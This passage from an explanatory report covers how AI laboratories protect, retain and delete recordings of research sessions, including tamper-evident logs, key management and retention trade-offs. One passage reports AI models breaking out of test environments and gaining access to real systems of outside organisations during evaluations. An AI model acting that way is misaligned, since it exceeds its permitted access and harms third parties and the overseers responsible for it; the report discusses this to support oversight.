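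Some encryption methods don't reveal whether a file has been changed. VideoSDK offers AES-GCM and AES-CTR, and recommends AES-GCM because it detects tampering. With AES-CTR, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. The characters 8 and 9 differ by a single bit in standard text encoding, so someone who knew where a log recorded "code=0.18" could change it to "code=0.19" without the key.

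The signed hashes discussed earlier address both problems. According to HashiCorp's *Validate the integrity of session recordings*, Boundary signs one list of hashes per recording, with a private key made for that recording. A key service outside Boundary protects the signing key. To check a recording, an administrator has the service unlock the signing key and a second secret key. Anyone who can unlock these keys and write to the storage could alter a file and sign it again, so a laboratory should give those two permissions to different people.

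A signature on each recording won't reveal that somebody has deleted an entire recording. A hash chain can, because it links every entry to the one before. If *m*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, *H* a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, each link is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ).

Changing or removing the third entry changes *h*₃ and every later value. An intruder who controls the machine could recalculate the whole chain, so the recorder has to send the latest value, perhaps once a minute, to a place the intruder can't alter.

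Forward-secure logs protect earlier entries without such constant contact. The recorder starts with a secret key *k*₁, which the person who will check the log also holds. It attaches to each entry a tag calculated from the entry and the current key, then replaces the key:

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ).

After each entry, the recorder hashes its key to make the next one and erases the old key. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in at entry 500 can forge entries from then on but can't produce valid tags for the first 499. The intruder can still cut off the end of the log, so the checker should expect entries at regular intervals and treat a long gap as suspicious.

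Neither method hides the entries, and hashes can reveal short ones. If a laboratory shares its chain of hashes but keeps the entries secret, an outsider who suspects that an entry reads "layers=48 width=6144" can hash that text with the previous link and compare the result with the shared hash. With 100 plausible layer counts and 100 widths, there are 10,000 combinations, which a laptop can test in under a second. The laboratory can prevent this by adding random bytes to every entry before hashing it and keeping those bytes secret along with the entry.

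If a laboratory encrypts a recording and then signs the encrypted file, an archive manager can check that the file is intact without being able to watch the recording.

### Lost keys and harder searches

A laboratory that loses its private key can no longer read its recordings, which is why some organisations destroy keys deliberately to delete data. VideoSDK displays a private key only once, when it is generated, and keeps no copy, so a customer who doesn't save it can't recover any recordings made with it. HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* points out that a company without a record of an intruder's movements may have to report the worst case, because it can't prove that the intruder took less. HashiCorp has a commercial interest in this argument, but an unreadable recording does leave investigators in much the same position as a missing one.

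Making several copies of the key protects against loss but gives thieves more places to look. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids much of that trade. Say the secret is 20. The laboratory picks a random slope, such as 7, draws the line *y* = 20 + 7*x* and gives three people the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is 27, 34 and 41. Any two of them can draw the line and find where it crosses zero. One point alone fits a line through any secret at all. (Real systems do this with large numbers and remainders.)

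Suppose that each year, each person has a 2 per cent chance of losing their copy or share and a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent. The figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any small chances.

| Backup | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 0.0008% | 3% |
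| Three shares, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Encryption can also cause problems less serious than a lost key. If a company runs several copies of the Auth Service and one can't reach the keys, some replays fail. Teleport warns that managing keys by hand makes such mistakes much more likely, and it doesn't allow manual key management in its cloud version. In December 2025, Teleport fixed a bug that let one failed upload of an encrypted recording block others.

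Encryption also makes recordings harder to search. VideoSDK's customers have to choose between encryption and automatic transcription, because the transcription software needs unencrypted recordings. Teleport's search covers only the summaries, and by default Teleport doesn't summarise sessions larger than 200 kilobytes. An investigator who wants to know where else a stolen key appeared probably won't find out by searching the summaries, since they are unlikely to include the key itself. She has to decrypt every recording and scan the full text.

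Scanning for secrets takes less work before encryption, while the recorder still has the readable text. But scanners gain new patterns every month, and checking old recordings against them requires decrypting those recordings. The program that does this can read the entire store, and its requests could exceed the daily limit on unlocked keys. It should have its own account, with a higher limit only while a scan is running. It should also report where it found a secret without copying the surrounding text.

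## Recording less and deleting sooner

Besides protecting its recordings with filters, access rules and encryption, a laboratory can record less or delete recordings sooner. Both measures leave less for an intruder to steal, but also less evidence for investigators.

### How exposure grows with time kept

If a laboratory records *r* hours of work a day and deletes each recording after *T* days, its store grows for the first *T* days. After that, each day's deletions match the day's additions, and the store stays at

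*S* = *rT*.

If 500 people each record six hours a day, they produce 3,000 hours of recordings daily. Keeping recordings for 90 days means storing 270,000 hours, and keeping them for a year means storing about 1.1 million. With no deletion date, the total keeps growing. Facebook's oldest logs with readable passwords reportedly dated from 2012, seven years before the company found the problem.

The number of working credentials in the store follows a different rule, because a credential stops being useful when it expires, even if the recording is still there. If the store captures *c* new credentials a day and each works for *L* days, the number that still work is

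*C* = *c* × min(*T*, *L*),

where min(*T*, *L*) is the shorter of the two periods. The table shows the result for ten captured credentials a day.

| Retention period | Credentials valid for half a day | Valid for 94 days | Valid for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 | 300 | 300 |
| 90 days | 5 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 year | 5 | 940 | 3,650 |

The retention period hardly matters when credentials expire after half a day, because any period of half a day or more leaves five working credentials in the store. If credentials last a year, each extra day of retention adds ten more working credentials, until the retention period reaches a year.

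The middle column uses a real figure from ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), the median of 94 days that organisations took to deal with leaked secrets found in GitHub repositories. Keys in an internal recording may well last longer, since nobody outside the company will see and report them.

In practice, a store contains both short-lived and long-lived credentials, and most of those that still work are long-lived. If nine of the ten credentials captured each day last half a day and one lasts a year, a 90-day store has about 95 working credentials, 90 of them long-lived. The formula also assumes that each captured credential is new. If a researcher's program prints the same permanent key every morning, deleting old recordings will never remove it from the store.

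The same formula applies to research ideas, with *L* as the time until competitors learn the idea some other way. The laboratory can't shorten *L* by revoking an idea as it would a key. Competitors might take a few months to discover for themselves that a data mixture fails, or they might never discover it, since companies rarely publish their failures. For most ideas *T* is therefore shorter than *L*, so each extra day of retention adds to the number of secret ideas in the store. The laboratory also can't make an unreleased model's outputs expire early, though they lose most of their value on release day.

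Deleting recordings soon protects old ideas better than current ones. A team that is still using a training recipe will open its configuration again next week, and the recorder will save it again. Deletion mostly removes recordings of abandoned work, including failed experiments.

Shorter retention also helps less against an intruder who stays. With a retention period of *T* days, someone who copies the whole store on arrival and then copies new recordings for *D* days gets *T* + *D* days of material. If the intruder stays for 122 days, cutting retention from a year to 30 days shrinks the store to about a twelfth of its size, but reduces the loss only from 487 days of recordings to 152, or about a third as much.

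### How long thefts go unnoticed

The main argument for keeping recordings is that companies often discover a slow theft long after it happened. In the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, the US Department of Justice says the trial evidence showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology between about May 2022 and April 2023. On 29 December 2023, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing. They then checked activity logs from his work laptop and found that he had uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account.

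The first of those thefts happened about 20 months before the tip, and the last about eight months before it. Logs kept for 90 days would have gone back only to the end of September 2023, after all the thefts had taken place. Logs kept for a year would have covered roughly the last four of the twelve months of thefts.

Old records of AI agents can matter in the same way. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity evaluations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it checked 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the incidents between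 April and July. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, it couldn't have checked April's runs in late July.

General estimates of how long intrusions go undetected vary widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated in 2025. The median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days overall, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. A report by IBM gives an overall mean of 183 days to identify a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The two reports cover different cases, and a few very long intrusions can raise a mean a great deal without moving the median.

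*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) reports that companies took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 the year before. That figure doesn't measure how long the insider had gone unnoticed, and most of the incidents came from careless staff. The 122 days for North Korean workers is probably the closest current figure for a laboratory worried about a spy on its payroll, though it leaves out workers who haven't been caught.

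A rough model shows what a longer retention period buys. Assume that the median delay is 122 days and that the chance of discovery is the same each day. The chance that the first day of the intrusion is still in the store when somebody discovers it is then

1 − 0.5^(*T*/122).

This gives 16 per cent for 30 days of retention, 40 per cent for 90 days, 87 per cent for a year and 98 per cent for two years. Keeping recordings for a second year doubles the size of the store and adds 11 percentage points. Some intruders stay hidden much longer than the model suggests. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days before detection in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access to a network, and advises companies to keep logs for well over 90 days.

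### Rules that set a minimum

Some organisations have no free choice, because a rule requires them to keep logs. Three such rules come up often in security planning:

- AU-11, in the NIST catalogue of security controls, calls for an organisation to keep audit records long enough to support later investigations. It leaves the number of days to the organisation.
- A White House memo of 22 May 2026, M-26-14, sets a minimum for US federal agencies. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, requires logs that staff can search immediately for six months and retrieve from an archive for a year.
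- PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires 12 months of audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available. It gives the reason that compromises often go unnoticed for a long time.

None of these generally applies to an AI laboratory's research recordings. The federal memo covers systems that companies run on an agency's behalf, except national security systems. It could apply to a laboratory that hosts a model for a government department, but only for that system. The card standard protects payment data, so a laboratory that sells subscriptions may have to follow it for its billing systems, which should have no connection to its research cluster. AU-11 applies only if a laboratory adopts the catalogue or signs a contract that requires it.

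The federal memo is also slightly inconsistent, because its baseline requires six months of searchable logs but the highest level that agencies must reach by a deadline requires only three. The memo replaced a stricter one from 2021. A government hosting service complied with the 2021 memo by keeping logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in slower storage, according to its page *M-21-31 compliance*. Vought writes that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had proved impractical for most agencies. At least one analyst feared that the change could do harm, according to CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026).

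Even where these rules apply, they mostly cover events, such as who logged in, what they opened and where data went. A company could follow them and still delete its screen recordings after a week. European privacy law is another reason to delete early, because it requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a recording of an employee at work is personal data.

### What to leave out of a recording

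The most drastic way to record less is to save only metadata, meaning commands, file names and byte counts, without anything that appeared on the screen. A metadata log might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
14:02:11  rlane  read  /ckpt/launch-candidate-3/part-07  8750000000 bytes
14:02:40  rlane  run   python sample.py
14:05:03  rlane  read  /notes/run-a.txt                  1120 bytes
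14:06:19  rlane  send  203.0.113.8                       1180 bytes
```

This log is much better at revealing stolen weights than stolen ideas. If the user had sent 8.75 billion bytes to an outside address, that would be suspicious even without a recording of her screen. But the last line shows only 1,180 bytes leaving the company, a minute after she opened a note of 1,120 bytes. She may have sent the note, or her computer may have checked for a software update. An investigator also can't tell what `sample.py` did unless somebody kept that version of the file.

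Metadata also misses text that never moves as a file. Prosecutors said Ding got around Google's monitoring by copying text out of documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. The log can also contain secrets. The name `launch-candidate-3` reveals a plan, and a command can contain a key, so the laboratory still has to mask credentials.

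A less drastic choice is to record in full only the sessions that touch weights. If one session in 20 does, the store of recordings shrinks by 95 per cent. But the remaining 5 per cent are the sessions most likely to show an unreleased model, so the risk falls by much less than that. A rule like this might have recorded none of Ding's thefts, since he took documents. The recorder also has to start before the researcher opens the weights, or it will miss the lead-up. It could hold the last ten minutes in memory and save them only if she opens a checkpoint.

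The laboratory could instead record everything, delete the contents early and keep the metadata for longer. The US National Archives set a precedent when, according to the technology site PUPUWEB, it required agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for at least 72 hours and security event logs for 30 months. If the laboratory kept contents for 30 days and metadata for a year, the store in the earlier example would hold 300 working year-long keys instead of 3,650, provided that masking keeps keys out of the metadata. An investigator who arrives on day 122 could still find out which files the suspect opened, but the recorded screens would be gone, including anything the suspect read in a chat window.

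Random sampling can easily miss rare events. If Anthropic had kept a random tenth of its evaluation runs, it would have had a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of keeping at least one of the six affected runs.

| Approach | What a thief can still find | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | File and project names, keys in commands | What was on the screen, what scripts did, copied text |
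| Full recording only for sessions that touch weights | The most sensitive sessions | Thefts of documents and ideas elsewhere |
| Contents for 30 days, metadata for a year | A month of contents, a year of names | The contents of any theft found after a month |
| A random tenth of sessions | A tenth of the contents | Most rare events |

Keeping contents briefly and metadata for longer seems the best default for human researchers. Its main weakness is that a leak or misuse may be discovered only after the contents have been deleted. Software can reduce this risk by checking each session's metadata just before the contents expire. If the session includes an unusually large download, or work at an odd hour on someone else's project, the software keeps the contents until a person has reviewed them. If the metadata looks normal, the contents are still deleted, even if a problem comes to light later.

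Agent transcripts should be kept longer because evaluators often need the agent's messages, not just file names, to tell a deliberate intrusion from a mistake about where the test environment ended. The laboratory can offset some of the added risk by giving agents short-lived credentials and setting stricter access rules for their transcripts.

### Deleting every copy

Deleting a recording from the store doesn't remove it from backups. If the laboratory deletes recordings after *T* days and keeps each backup for *B* days, a recording may appear in a backup made just before its deletion. The last copy then disappears after

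*T* + *B* days.

If a laboratory keeps recordings for 30 days and backups for 90, a recording can survive for 120 days. If the recordings capture ten new keys a day, each valid for a year, a thief with access to the backups could find 1,200 working keys, compared with 300 if no copies outlasted the 30 days. Restoring an old backup also brings back deleted recordings, so the laboratory needs to keep a list of their IDs and delete them again after every restoration.

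Search indexes cause a similar delay. Search software often marks a recording as deleted, which hides it from the results, but removes its words from disk only later, when it rebuilds that part of the index. A summary may have no deletion date. Each summary, index entry and clip should carry the ID of the recording it came from, so one command can find them all. Meta couldn't do this for individual employees after it separated its recordings from their identities.

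The laboratory can't delete some copies. An engineer may have downloaded a clip, and an alert may have gone to another company's monitoring service. If the laboratory has trained a model on the recordings, deleting them doesn't remove what the model learned.

To test whether deletion works, an administrator can record a session containing a made-up phrase, let the recording expire and then search for the phrase in the store, the index, the summaries and a restored backup.

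### Deletion by destroying the key

Encrypting recordings lets a laboratory effectively delete copies it cannot find. If the laboratory destroys the only key to a recording, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including copies on old backup disks and stolen copies that the thief has not yet decrypted.

A laboratory that uses envelope encryption and wants to erase recordings by destroying a key has to destroy the private key, which makes every recording that depends on it unreadable. Each recording's locked data key is stored next to the recording, so backups contain it too. Erasing the data key from the live store achieves little, because anyone with a backup and the private key can still unlock the copy.

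The laboratory can delete recordings more precisely if it changes its private key more often. Suppose it creates a new key each month and wants to keep recordings for 30 days. It can't destroy January's key until the recordings from 31 January are 30 days old, and by then those from 1 January are 60 days old. With a new key each day, no recording is kept more than a day past the 30-day limit, but the laboratory has to manage about 30 keys at any time.

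To delete a single recording early, the laboratory can store each recording's encrypted data key in a small separate database whose backups are kept only briefly. Erasing a key makes its recording unreadable once those backups expire, and the other recordings stay usable.

Destroying a key leaves summaries, search indexes and downloads readable unless the laboratory encrypted them under the same key. It also fails if someone kept a copy of the key. A thief who has copied the encrypted files could wait for a way to break the encryption, perhaps with a future quantum computer, but by then most training recipes would be long out of date.

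An insider could also use deletion to destroy evidence, and destroying one key is quicker than erasing terabytes of video. At its highest level, Vought's memo calls for "two-gate approvals" when agencies retire logs, which appears to mean two separate approvals beforehand. A laboratory could let scheduled deletions run automatically and require two people to approve any others.

### When a court stops the deletion

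A laboratory can't guarantee that it will delete recordings on schedule, because a court may order it to keep them. In late 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary private chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*).

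OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider or narrow the order, and she refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI then appealed. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy promises. It said the preserved data was stored separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

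The two sides agreed to end the order, and on 9 October Wang signed a new one that freed OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September onward, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts. In late October, OpenAI said it was still storing limited user data from April to September 2025.

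The order lasted 136 days, so if traffic was steady, a log store that normally held 30 days of API outputs would have held about 166 days' worth by the end, more than five times as much.

Some customers had an agreement under which OpenAI never logged their prompts or answers. The order didn't affect them, because there was nothing to preserve. Not recording the most sensitive content therefore protects it better than promising to delete it.

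The case concerned customers' chats, but a court could make a similar order about research recordings, for example if a rival accused the laboratory of stealing its methods. US courts also expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. A system that destroys keys automatically therefore needs a way to keep the keys for some recordings. If one monthly key covers the whole company, keeping it for one project leaves everyone's recordings from that month readable. With separate keys for each project, the laboratory can keep the keys that the case requires and destroy the others on schedule.
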